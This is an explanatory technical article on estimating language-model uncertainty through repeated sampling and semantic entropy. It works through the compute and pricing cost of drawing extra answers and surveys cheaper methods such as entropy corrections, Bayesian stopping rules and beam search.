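# The compute cost of uncertainty estimation for language models, and cheaper substitutes for repeated sampling

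## How sampling several answers measures uncertainty

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong (a confidence score should be lower). Language models' wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, so readers usually can't tell from the wording which are wrong. One well-studied way to detect wrong answers is to ask the model the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Full sampling does this systematically by generating several complete answers to one query, typically 5 to 20, and scoring how much they disagree. The extra answers take more compute, so researchers look for substitutes, which are hard to follow without first understanding full sampling.

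Repeating a question can expose errors because many of them are arbitrary and vary between answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions each time, it sometimes correctly names the G12C form of the KRAS protein and sometimes incorrectly names the G12D form. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Repeating the question does not expose an error that the model makes every time, because the answers do not vary.

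### Tokens, temperature and hidden states

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. *From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide for researchers, describes the process as a loop: the model predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. At each turn the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

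pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. Higher temperatures make the output more varied. For example, if there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.67 at temperature 1 and 0.51 at temperature 2.

At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Ten runs should then give the same answer, leaving no disagreement to measure. (Commercial services return varying text even at this setting, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, but that variation shouldn't be used to measure uncertainty.) Full sampling therefore needs a temperature above zero, so that the software draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, and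 a different early draw can lead to a different answer.

A model is a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of internal activations for each token. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the final layer's hidden state at the latest position encodes the whole context so far, and one linear map turns it into the logits. The simplest form of full sampling needs only the text of the answers, but several of the methods that use less compute need hidden states or token probabilities.

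### Why token probabilities alone mislead

Estimating uncertainty from the token probabilities of a single answer would avoid repeated sampling, but the estimate depends on the answer's length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer appears more uncertain only because it is longer. The usual fix is to average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) observe in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this often works in practice but has little theoretical justification.

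The harder problem is that one meaning can be worded in many ways, and a model divides its probability among them. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Counting the three strings as different answers gives an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that split its probability in the same proportions between Paris, Rome and London would also get 0.94, even though it would be less certain which city is the capital. Merging the two wordings of Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

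Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which is the entropy calculated after merging answers that have the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 article. The models both papers tested are long out of date, so the papers are now useful mainly for their procedure.

### Drawing the answers and grouping them

The first step is to draw N answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1. They also limited each token choice to the fifty most likely tokens and to the smallest set of tokens holding 90% of the probability, which excludes very unlikely ones. The temperature has to be high enough that the answers differ, but not so high that they get worse. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia questions at 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. Herbold and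 Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, remark that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model. An uncertainty score therefore applies only to a model with particular sampling settings, and a cut-off tuned at one temperature may not suit another.

The software then groups the answers by meaning, using an entailment model, which is a language model that classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other. The software gives the model the question along with both answers, because a short answer like "Paris" makes a full claim only as a reply to a question like "What is the capital of France?"

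The algorithm compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of each existing group and opens a new group if none matches. For ten answers, this usually takes fewer than the 45 comparisons needed to check every pair. It takes nine if all the answers agree and 45 if they all differ. Kuhn and colleagues used a small specialised entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters. They checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues preferred to prompt a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, for the same judgement.

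Grouping can go wrong even when the entailment model judges entailment correctly. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The year alone does not imply the exact date, so the algorithm put these answers in two groups, and the entropy was high even though the answers did not disagree on anything important. How fine the groups should be depends on what the asker needs, and the entailment model has no information about that. Some later methods avoid strict groups by scoring how similar each pair of answers is and computing the entropy from those scores. Herbold and Lemmerich describe this as soft clustering in place of hard clustering.

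### Computing the two scores

Suppose an operator asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Nine answers mean Canberra, in various wordings, and one means Sydney. A weaker model, asked the same question ten times, splits its answers 4-3-2-1 among Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

Self-consistency is the share of the sampled answers that agree with the chosen answer. If the chosen answer is the most common one, the first model scores 0.9 and the second 0.4. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to get more answers right. They sampled forty worked solutions to a problem and took a majority vote. In their additional studies, they also reported that larger majorities were associated with higher accuracy on grade-school maths problems, and suggested using the size of the majority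 as an uncertainty estimate.

Discrete semantic entropy uses the whole split:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the groups, and p is the number of answers in a group divided by N.

| Meaning | First model: answers | −p ln p | Second model: answers | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 9 | 0.095 | 4 | 0.367 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.230 | 3 | 0.361 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.322 |
| Perth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.230 |
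| Total (H) | 10 | 0.33 | 10 | 1.28 |

With ten answers, H ranges from 0, when all agree, to 2.30, when no two agree. The original version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its probability under the model. The discrete version counts how many answers share each meaning, so it works even on a model that returns only text. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

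A split of 4-1-1-1-1-1-1 has the same self-consistency as 4-3-2-1, 0.4, but its entropy is 1.75 instead of 1.28 because the dissenting answers are more scattered. Semantic entropy also describes the query as a whole, so a user of the second model who receives "Perth" gets the same 1.28 as a user who receives "Canberra". Self-consistency describes a particular answer, and would be 0.1 for Perth and 0.4 for Canberra. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates query-level scores from scores for a query and answer together. The distinction is easy to miss in practice, since Farquhar and colleagues, for example, judged correctness on a separate answer drawn at a temperature of 0.1 and not on any of the ten that produced the score.

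### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually evaluate an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Take five answered questions. The three correct answers have semantic entropies of 0, 0.33 and 0.69, and the two wrong ones have 0.61 and 1.28. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answer at 1.28 outranks all three correct ones, while the wrong answer at 0.61 outranks two of them and falls below the third. Five pairs out of six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

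AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. For the same reason, an AUROC of 0.83 can't be used to work out how likely the answer at 0.61 is to be wrong. Reading that probability from the score requires calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of being correct: of all the answers given with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. A score can have either property without the other. If a model is right 60% of the time and its operator labels every answer "60% confident", the labels are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling answers apart. If every correct answer gets 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is poor, because the answers given 98% confidence are all wrong.

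Semantic entropy is not a probability, so calibration does not directly apply to it. Self-consistency gives a share of answers, which can be read as a probability, so that nine matching answers out of ten would mean a 90% chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested when that reading holds. For each question they drew fifty answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, took the share of the largest group as the confidence, and checked how often that group was correct. They ran more than 650 such experiments, on models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters and on four sets of maths and factual questions.

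Nearly all base models, which have only had the initial training to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Models with further training to follow instructions were often overconfident, meaning their answers agreed more often than they were right. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on maths problems, but it made base models underconfident. On the grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always correct but held only a weak plurality, so its share of the samples understated their accuracy.

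The explanation starts from the training loss, the quantity that training drives down. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from it would lower the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. For this argument to hold, training must reward accurate probabilities, which the reinforcement-style training that often follows instruction tuning does not do. The model must also be able to predict, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed, which is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation. Part of the argument is proved and part is conjecture, but the experiments fit it. The assistants people use have had the further training and often reason at length, so neither condition can be assumed for them. Agreement among their answers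 may still rank the answers usefully, but it should not be read as a percentage chance of being right without a check.

Researchers can check a raw score by collecting answers whose correctness is known and fitting a curve from the score to the observed frequency of correct answers. Kang and colleagues list the common ways to fit this curve, including logistic regression. If the curve always rises with the score, the order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

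### What an operator does with the score

An operator sets a threshold for the uncertainty score. When the score exceeds it, the system can decline to answer, warn the user, search for documents and answer again from those, or hand the query to a person. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the first three. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows.

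Answering all five questions above gives an accuracy of 60%. With a threshold of 1.0, the system declines one question and gets three of the remaining four right. With a threshold of 0.6, it declines three and gets the other two right, but its answer to one of the declined questions was also correct. The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal, a search or a few minutes of someone's time.

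Some of these decisions need only a good ranking. A clinic whose staff can review fifty answers a day can send them the fifty with the highest uncertainty scores, even if the scores do not match actual error rates. A rule such as "refer any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong" also needs calibrated probabilities. An operator who applies that rule to raw agreement among an instruction-tuned model's answers will probably refer too few.

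## What the extra answers cost

Ten extra answers usually take less than ten times as much compute as the first, because the model needs to process the prompt only once, however many answers it writes. The saving is large for long prompts with short answers and close to nothing for short prompts with long answers. Some ways of buying the answers eliminate the saving.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

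A model handles a query in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel, including any instructions and attached documents. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and no step can start until the previous one has finished.

A token takes roughly the same arithmetic in either stage, but decode uses the hardware much less efficiently because the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory at every step. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024 that researchers in this field still test, has about 16 GB of weights. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 TB a second, so each step takes at least 4.8 milliseconds and a 300-token answer takes at least 1.4 seconds. The chip's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. Prefill reads the weights once for many prompt tokens together, which is the main reason an input token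 takes less chip time than an output token.

Memory is the other constraint. To write a token, the model uses two vectors, a key and a value, that it computed for every earlier token at every layer. Servers store these vectors in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. For Llama 3.1 8B, they take up about 0.13 MB per token, or 6.6 GB for a prompt of 50,000 tokens. Eleven answers, each with its own copy, would need 72 GB, but an 80 GB H100 has only 64 GB left after loading the weights. The prompt's part of the cache is identical for all eleven answers, so a server that stores it once needs only about 7 GB in total.

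### The multiplier

Let P be the number of tokens in the prompt, T the number in an answer, and r the price of an output token relative to an input token. Counted in input tokens, a single answer costs P + rT. If the model processes the prompt once, N extra answers add N·rT. Dividing the new total by the cost of a single answer gives the multiplier:

1 + N·rT / (P + rT)

The fraction rT / (P + rT) is output's share of the original bill. If that share is 60%, each extra answer adds 60% of the original bill.

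On current price lists, r is 5 or a little above. OpenAI's *Flagship models* (November 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. That makes r 5 for both models, and it is 6 for the model OpenAI lists as chat-latest. It is also 5 for every Claude model on Anthropic's *Pricing* (October 2026) and for the newer model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Google's models vary the most, from 5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to just over 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

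Take r = 5 and N = 10, with GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. An ordinary chat query might have a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 300. One answer costs 2 cents, of which output is 60%, so ten more bring the bill to 14 cents and the multiplier is 7.0. (At Flash-Lite's ratio it would be 8.1.)

If a long document brings the prompt to 50,000 tokens and the answer still has 300, one answer costs 41 cents, nearly all of it for reading the prompt. Ten more answers add the same 12 cents as before, so the total is only 1.3 times the cost of one answer. A single step of an AI agent often also involves much more reading than writing, because the agent rereads a long history to write a short command.

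A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, is at the other extreme. Google's output prices include thinking tokens, so T must include both the reasoning and the visible answer. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an output of 5,000, one answer costs $0.21 and eleven cost $2.21. The multiplier is 10.6, so sharing the prompt saves almost nothing.

These figures use prices as a stand-in for compute. An operator that rents a model can treat them as the actual cost, but one that runs its own should measure r on its own servers, because a provider's ratio also reflects its margins and how it wants customers to behave.

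### How providers bill several answers

The formula counts the cost of the prompt once. Until recently, a simple way to get several answers on those terms was to set n, a parameter in OpenAI's older chat interface that returns several answers to one request. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the customer pays for the generated tokens of all the answers, and a reply in the developer forum thread *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?* adds that the extra outputs are the only extra charge. But newer models reject the parameter, even when it is set to 1, and OpenAI's recommended interface does not have it. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* says the company removed it, "leaving only one generation."

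Google's interface can also return several candidate answers to one request. In 2024 Google defined a request's total token count as the prompt's tokens plus those of all the candidates, which counts the prompt once. ZenMux, a gateway to several companies' models, likewise says the input is typically billed once.

Without such a parameter, an operator has to send eleven separate requests. If the provider charges full price for the prompt each time, the total cost is exactly 11 times that of a single request, regardless of prompt and answer length. In the long-document case, the bill rises from 41 cents to $4.53. A server that processed the document only once could do the same job for 53 cents at the same token prices.

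Prompt caching removes most of the difference. The provider stores the prompt's processed state and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes holding "KV cache representations" in memory for five minutes or an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for thirty minutes and, for the GPT-6.2 models, 5% of the normal input price to read it back. Anthropic also charges 1.25 times its input price for a five-minute write, and between 2.5% and 10% of the input price for a read, depending on the model.

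If w is the relative price of a cache write and c is the relative price of a cache read, eleven answers (N = 10) cost wP + NcP + (N + 1)rT. The table compares this with the cost of the other two ways of paying at OpenAI's rates, with a single uncached answer as the baseline.

| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Prompt charged once | Prompt cached (w = 1.25, c = 0.05) | Prompt charged every time |
|---|---|---|---|
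| 1,000 and 300 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 11 |
| 50,000 and 300 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 1,000 and 5,000 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 11 |

Caching saves nothing if an operator sends all eleven requests at once. Anthropic caches a prompt only once the response to it has begun, and Spring (2025), a software project whose tools connect Java programs to Anthropic's models, warns that concurrent requests can't use the entry. The model therefore processes the full prompt eleven times. If the provider bills every request as a cache write, the long-document multiplier is 13.7, which is worse than not caching. The operator can avoid this by sending one request, waiting for the first token, and then sending the other ten.

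Prompts must also be long enough to cache. Spring listed minimum lengths of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for the Claude models of October 2025. A 1,000-token prompt falls just short of the lowest minimum, so caching would not lower the 11 for an ordinary chat query. Caching would not apply to the reasoning query either, but it would make little difference there.

The table leaves out the cost of storing cached prompts, which take up memory that other customers could use. Google bills for this storage separately. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it charges $0.50 to store a million tokens for an hour, two-thirds of the $0.75 it charges to process them initially. Storing a prompt for the minute or so that sampling takes is cheap, but keeping it for hours in case someone asks about it again may cost more than reprocessing it.

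Answers that use tools are more expensive to repeat. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each. If every extra answer to the chat query runs its own search, the ten searches add 10 cents to the 14 cents. The retrieved pages also add input tokens. These pages may differ between answers, so the answers share less of their prompt.

### Comparing the meanings

Semantic entropy also requires grouping the answers by meaning. Each comparison takes two calls to the entailment model, one in each direction, so checking all 45 pairs of ten answers takes 90 calls. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, round this to N² for N answers in their compute formula. Comparing each answer with only one representative per group can take fewer calls. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, treat the work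 for this method as proportional to the number of groups times N. Ten answers that all agree need only 18 calls.

Whether this matters depends on which model compares the answers. Suppose each call contains a 50-token question and two 300-token answers, or 650 tokens in all. Ninety calls then use 58,500 input tokens. An entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters does about 1/67 as much arithmetic per token as a language model with 100 billion, so the ninety calls take less compute than the larger model needs to process 900 input tokens. That adds about 0.35 to the chat query's multiplier of 7.0.

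If the operator instead asks the large model to judge every pair, the comparisons cost nearly four times as much as the ten extra answers, and the multiplier rises from 7 to 30. With a judge that costs a quarter as much, as Sol does relative to Astra, the multiplier is still about 13. If the operator uses representatives, the cheaper judge adds only 1.2 to the multiplier when the answers agree, but there is no saving when every answer differs.

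Farquhar and colleagues preferred a general-purpose model as the judge, which was practical for them partly because most of their answers were short. It's a poor default for answers of several hundred tokens. Reasoning models produce long outputs, but this is less of a problem because the judge needs to see only the final answers. Where the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, string matching can replace the judge and takes almost no compute.

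### Waiting time and capacity

Phillips and colleagues object that the computation needed for sampling grows in proportion to the number of samples, which makes the latency, or waiting time, "unacceptable in many applications." The computation does grow that way, but the waiting time need not, because a server can generate the answers in parallel. The wait would be eleven times as long if the model generated them one after another.

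On an idle server, generating the extra answers together adds little delay, because one reading of the weights serves every answer in progress. For Llama 3.1 8B with a 1,000-token prompt and 300-token answers, each step near the end of a single answer reads 16 GB of weights and 0.17 GB of cached keys and values. With eleven answers, the keys and values grow to at most 1.9 GB, which raises the total read, and the minimum time per step, by about a tenth.

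Long prompts weaken this argument. With 50,000 tokens in the prompt, each answer has 6.6 GB of keys and values to read at every step. Storing the prompt once saves memory, but unless the software also shares the reads, generating eleven answers still requires reading 72 GB per step, and each step takes about four times as long as it would for one answer. The price-based multiplier of 1.3 does not include this slowdown, because providers mostly charge the same for an output token however long the prompt is. Anthropic, for example, charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. One exception is a Gemini Pro preview model, whose output price in March 2026 was $12 per million tokens, rising to $18 when the prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. For an operator that runs its own servers, sampling over long documents should therefore cost more than the formula gives.

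The user also waits for the slowest of the eleven answers, and then for the comparison of meanings. A system that only attaches a warning can show the first answer as the model writes it and add the warning later, but a system that may decline to answer has to withhold the answer until the score is ready. An agent that checks each of forty steps before acting is delayed forty times.

A busy server has no spare capacity for the extra answers. If it can generate 110 answers at a time, it can serve 110 people with one answer each, or ten people with eleven each while the other hundred wait. Full sampling uses up throughput, the total work a server finishes in a given time, even when no individual user notices a delay. An operator whose servers are full every afternoon can therefore badly underestimate how much capacity sampling takes by testing it on an idle machine.

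Providers charge less for requests that can wait. A million output tokens from Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $3.75 at Google's standard rate, $6.75 with priority, and $1.875 in a batch that Google processes when it has capacity. Anthropic also takes 50% off batch requests. OpenAI takes 30% off certain background requests if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% off if the customer can wait up to eight hours.

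At half price, ten extra answers cost five times as much as the original, even if the provider charges for the prompt every time, so the multiplier is 6.0 in all three cases. For the reasoning query, that is down from 10.6. Caching at the standard rate is cheaper for the long document, with a multiplier of 2.0, and Anthropic lets customers combine the two discounts. The scores arrive too late to stop a bad answer from reaching the user, but an operator can still use them to audit earlier answers or collect examples for training a cheaper estimator.

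### Is it really five to ten times?

By a common estimate, full sampling takes five to ten times as much compute as a single answer, which is in effect the number of answers sampled. Phillips and colleagues' formula multiplies the combined length of prompt and answer by the number of samples, then adds the entailment calls. This is the right calculation for separate requests without caching, but it overstates the compute needed when the model processes the prompt only once. It also treats input and output tokens as requiring equal compute.

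With ten extra answers, r = 5 and a prompt that the model processes once, the multiplier is between 5 and 10 when output makes up 40% to 90% of the original bill. For a 1,000-token prompt, that means an answer of about 130 to 1,800 tokens. The estimate is reasonable for ordinary chat, too high for questions about long documents if the operator shares or caches the prompt, and slightly too low for reasoning models. With only five extra answers, the multiplier cannot exceed 6, so taking fewer samples is the most direct way to reduce the cost.

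Published measurements are consistent with the estimate, but mostly because they count tokens. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) recorded how many tokens various methods needed per query. Methods that sample several answers used almost exactly ten times as many as those that score a single answer: an average of 430.2 against 43.3 with Qwen3.5-4B on questions about medical records, and 209.7 against 20.8 with Gemma4-4B on questions about news articles.

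The count covers only generated tokens, so it measures decoding work accurately but is a poor guide to total cost. It leaves out the records and articles the model had to read, as well as any entailment calls. Semantic entropy and self-consistency therefore have the same token count, although only semantic entropy needs an entailment model. At r = 5, if an article and its question came to 1,000 tokens, ten 20-token answers would cost 1.8 times as much as one, even though they contain ten times as many generated tokens.

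Gabriel and Wang tested short factual questions with no supporting text. Their method reads its score from one answer, and they put its generation cost at roughly an eleventh of the cost of one answer plus ten samples, not counting the comparison of meanings. Even with questions this short, sharing the prompt lowers the multiplier. If a question takes 40 tokens and its answer 5, the multiplier falls from 11 to 4.8. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, this raises the cost of a query from about a twentieth of a cent to a quarter of a cent, which many operators could pay without noticing. The same multiplier would add about 80 cents to a reasoning query.

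### The scale of a large provider

A provider with billions of queries a day would certainly notice the extra computation. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT's users sent more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. A month earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* that an average query used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. Multiplying the two figures gives 850 megawatt-hours a day, or an average of about 35 megawatts. That August, Google estimated that the median text prompt to its own assistant used 0.24 watt-hours.

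If every one of those prompts had been an ordinary chat query with ten extra answers, the multiplier of 7.0 would have raised the power draw to about 250 megawatts. The draw would have been 375 megawatts at the reasoning model's multiplier of 10.6, and about 46 megawatts at the long document's 1.3. These figures are rough because they assume that energy use rises by the same ratio as price, and because the query data are more than a year old, from a time when fewer people used these systems. A provider would still hesitate to sample on every query because, at 7.0, it would need six more data centres to check the answers for each one used to generate them.

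For a service that handles a mixture of queries, N extra answers per query multiply total spending by one plus N times output's share of that spending. Averaging the individual queries' multipliers gives the wrong figure because expensive queries make up more of the bill. In an equal mix of the three example queries, the multipliers average 6.3, but output accounts for only 35% of the combined cost because reading the long documents is the largest expense. Ten extra answers to every query would therefore multiply the operator's spending by 4.5, as long as the model reads each prompt only once. Generating extra answers for only some queries would cost less, but the saving would depend on which queries the operator chose, since ten extra answers to one reasoning query cost as much as ten extra answers to each of almost seventeen chat queries.

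## Getting by with fewer samples

Cutting the extra answers from ten to five lowers the multiplier for the ordinary chat query from 7.0 to 4.0. But a small sample gives a poor estimate of how the model's answers are distributed.

### Why a few answers mislead

If the 4-3-2-1 split among Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth reflects the model's true probabilities, the true entropy is 1.28. A sample of ten answers will then miss Perth 35% of the time, and a sample of five will miss it 59% of the time. A meaning missing from the sample adds nothing to the calculated entropy, so the estimate is too low on average: 1.11 with ten answers, 0.93 with five and 0.49 with two.

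The estimate is also noisy. With two answers, it is 0 if they agree and 0.69 if they differ. This model's two answers agree 30% of the time, and it then looks as certain as a model that always answers Canberra. The stronger model answers Canberra nine times in ten. If each model gives two answers, the weaker one correctly gets the higher entropy 57% of the time, the two tie 37% of the time, and the stronger one gets the higher entropy about 5% of the time.

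McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the bias on five instruction-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true entropy of a real model's answers, so they used the estimate from 100 answers instead. Estimates from ten answers were too low on average, and the errors were largest on biomedical questions, which can have many acceptable answers.

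Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. It uses the share of answers whose meaning appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. In a 4-3-2-1 sample, only Perth appears once, so the next answer has an estimated chance of about 10% of having a new meaning. The standard version of the correction shrinks the observed shares by a tenth and gives rare meanings extra weight, which raises the entropy from 1.28 to 1.45. McCabe and colleagues' version also uses the similarity between answers to estimate the number of meanings. On the biomedical questions, their version cut the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83.

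A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily catch more wrong answers, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) introduced another correction and tested both its accuracy and how well it detects wrong answers. In simulations with ten draws and more than ten equally likely meanings, it cut the typical error from 1.39 nats to 0.49. On questions put to five language models, it and several older corrections detected wrong answers only slightly better than uncorrected entropy, and their average AUROCs were within 0.001 of one another. The best method in that test estimated the number of distinct meanings without calculating entropy.

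The gain is small partly because these corrections do nothing when all the answers agree. In that case, no meaning appears exactly once, so the estimate stays at zero. Extra samples may not help much either if the model's answers hardly vary. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that instruction-tuned models may give answers with nearly the same meaning even when they are uncertain.

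The benefit of more samples does level off. In *HEDGE* (2025), a study of a 7-billion-parameter model answering questions about medical images, semantic entropy was useless with one sample and stabilised at around 10 to 15, after which more samples rarely added over 0.01 or 0.02 to the AUROC. (Each extra sample also came with an extra distorted copy of the image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.)

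### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes compute if some queries need fewer than others. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) keep a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy and stop sampling when that distribution is narrow enough.

They start with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Suppose there are K possible meanings, and cⱼ of the N answers so far have meaning j. The updated belief is Dirichlet(α + c₁, …, α + c_K), where α is a small count given to every meaning in advance. If h is the unknown entropy, its expected value is

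E[h] = ψ(Kα + N + 1) − Σⱼ [(α + cⱼ) / (Kα + N)] · ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With two possible meanings and α = 1, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.46, and ten matching answers give 0.25. The usual calculation gives 0 in both cases, although ten matching answers are much better evidence of certainty than two.

The estimator also uses the probability of each generated text. A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of its observed wordings. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4. Once both have appeared, the meaning they share must have a probability of at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for all other meanings. The estimator rules out any set of probabilities that breaks these limits and averages over the rest numerically. Even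 one answer can therefore be informative, because the entropy must be near zero if the answer's text has a probability near one.

Using the text probabilities probably accounts for most of the improvement when the number of samples is fixed. With two samples, the answers either match or differ, so an estimator that uses only the counts has just two possible scores, whatever its formula. The text probabilities can distinguish cases that would otherwise get the same score, but they restrict the method to models that return token probabilities.

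In practice K, the number of meanings, is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues learn from a training set how often each value of K occurs and average over those values. For each combination of model and dataset, they used 200 prompts with 100 answers each, which is 20,000 answers before the system scores its first query.

The rule is to keep sampling until

Var[h] ≤ γ

where γ is the variance the operator will accept. The paper prints the inequality the other way round, both in the text and in the algorithm, but that must be a mistake. It would stop the sampling while the estimate was still poor, and the paper itself explains that a larger γ means accepting a worse estimate in exchange for fewer samples.

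Ciosek and colleagues tested three models, with 3, 7 and 24 billion parameters, on four sets of factual and maths questions. On average, their method needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. For the ordinary chat query, cutting the extra answers from ten to 5.9 lowers the multiplier from 7.0 to about 4.5. Saving four answers per query offsets the 20,000 training answers after roughly 5,000 queries.

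For the same number of samples, the Bayesian estimator's advantage over discrete semantic entropy is largest when there are very few. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC with two samples was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76. The Bayesian estimator with two samples was still slightly worse than discrete semantic entropy with five.

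A stopping rule also makes the user wait, because the system has to check each answer before deciding whether to request another. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seer Self-Consistency*, measured this delay for similar rules that decide when to stop collecting votes on a maths problem. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on one set of problems, early stopping cut the tokens per problem from 29,800 to 19,400 but raised the waiting time from 8.4 seconds to 12.4. Their own method first draws several quick answers without reasoning, then uses their entropy to decide how many full solutions to generate in parallel. It used 17,700 tokens and took 5.3 seconds, and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.0%. They measured the accuracy of the majority answer, not the quality of an uncertainty score, but sampling in sequence would cause much the same delay in both cases.

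Drawing answers in batches of three would shorten the wait but lose some of the token saving. The later batches could also reuse the cached prompt.

### Avoiding duplicate answers

When answers are short, many samples are exact repeats. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from a 4-billion-parameter model. For answers of two to four tokens, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one word for word. Repeats show that an answer is common, but the model has already calculated that answer's probability, so estimating it by counting repeats uses unnecessary compute.

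Beam search avoids repeats by keeping the M most probable partial answers at every step and extending each of them. The result is M different answers, each with a known probability. Fadeeva and colleagues then measure how far these alternatives differ in meaning from the answer the user receives:

U = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − s(bᵢ, y))

Here y is the delivered answer, bᵢ is the i-th answer from the beam search, and s is their similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1. The weight wᵢ is the probability of bᵢ divided by the total probability of all M answers. Without the weights, an answer with a probability of 0.01 would count as much as one with 0.9.

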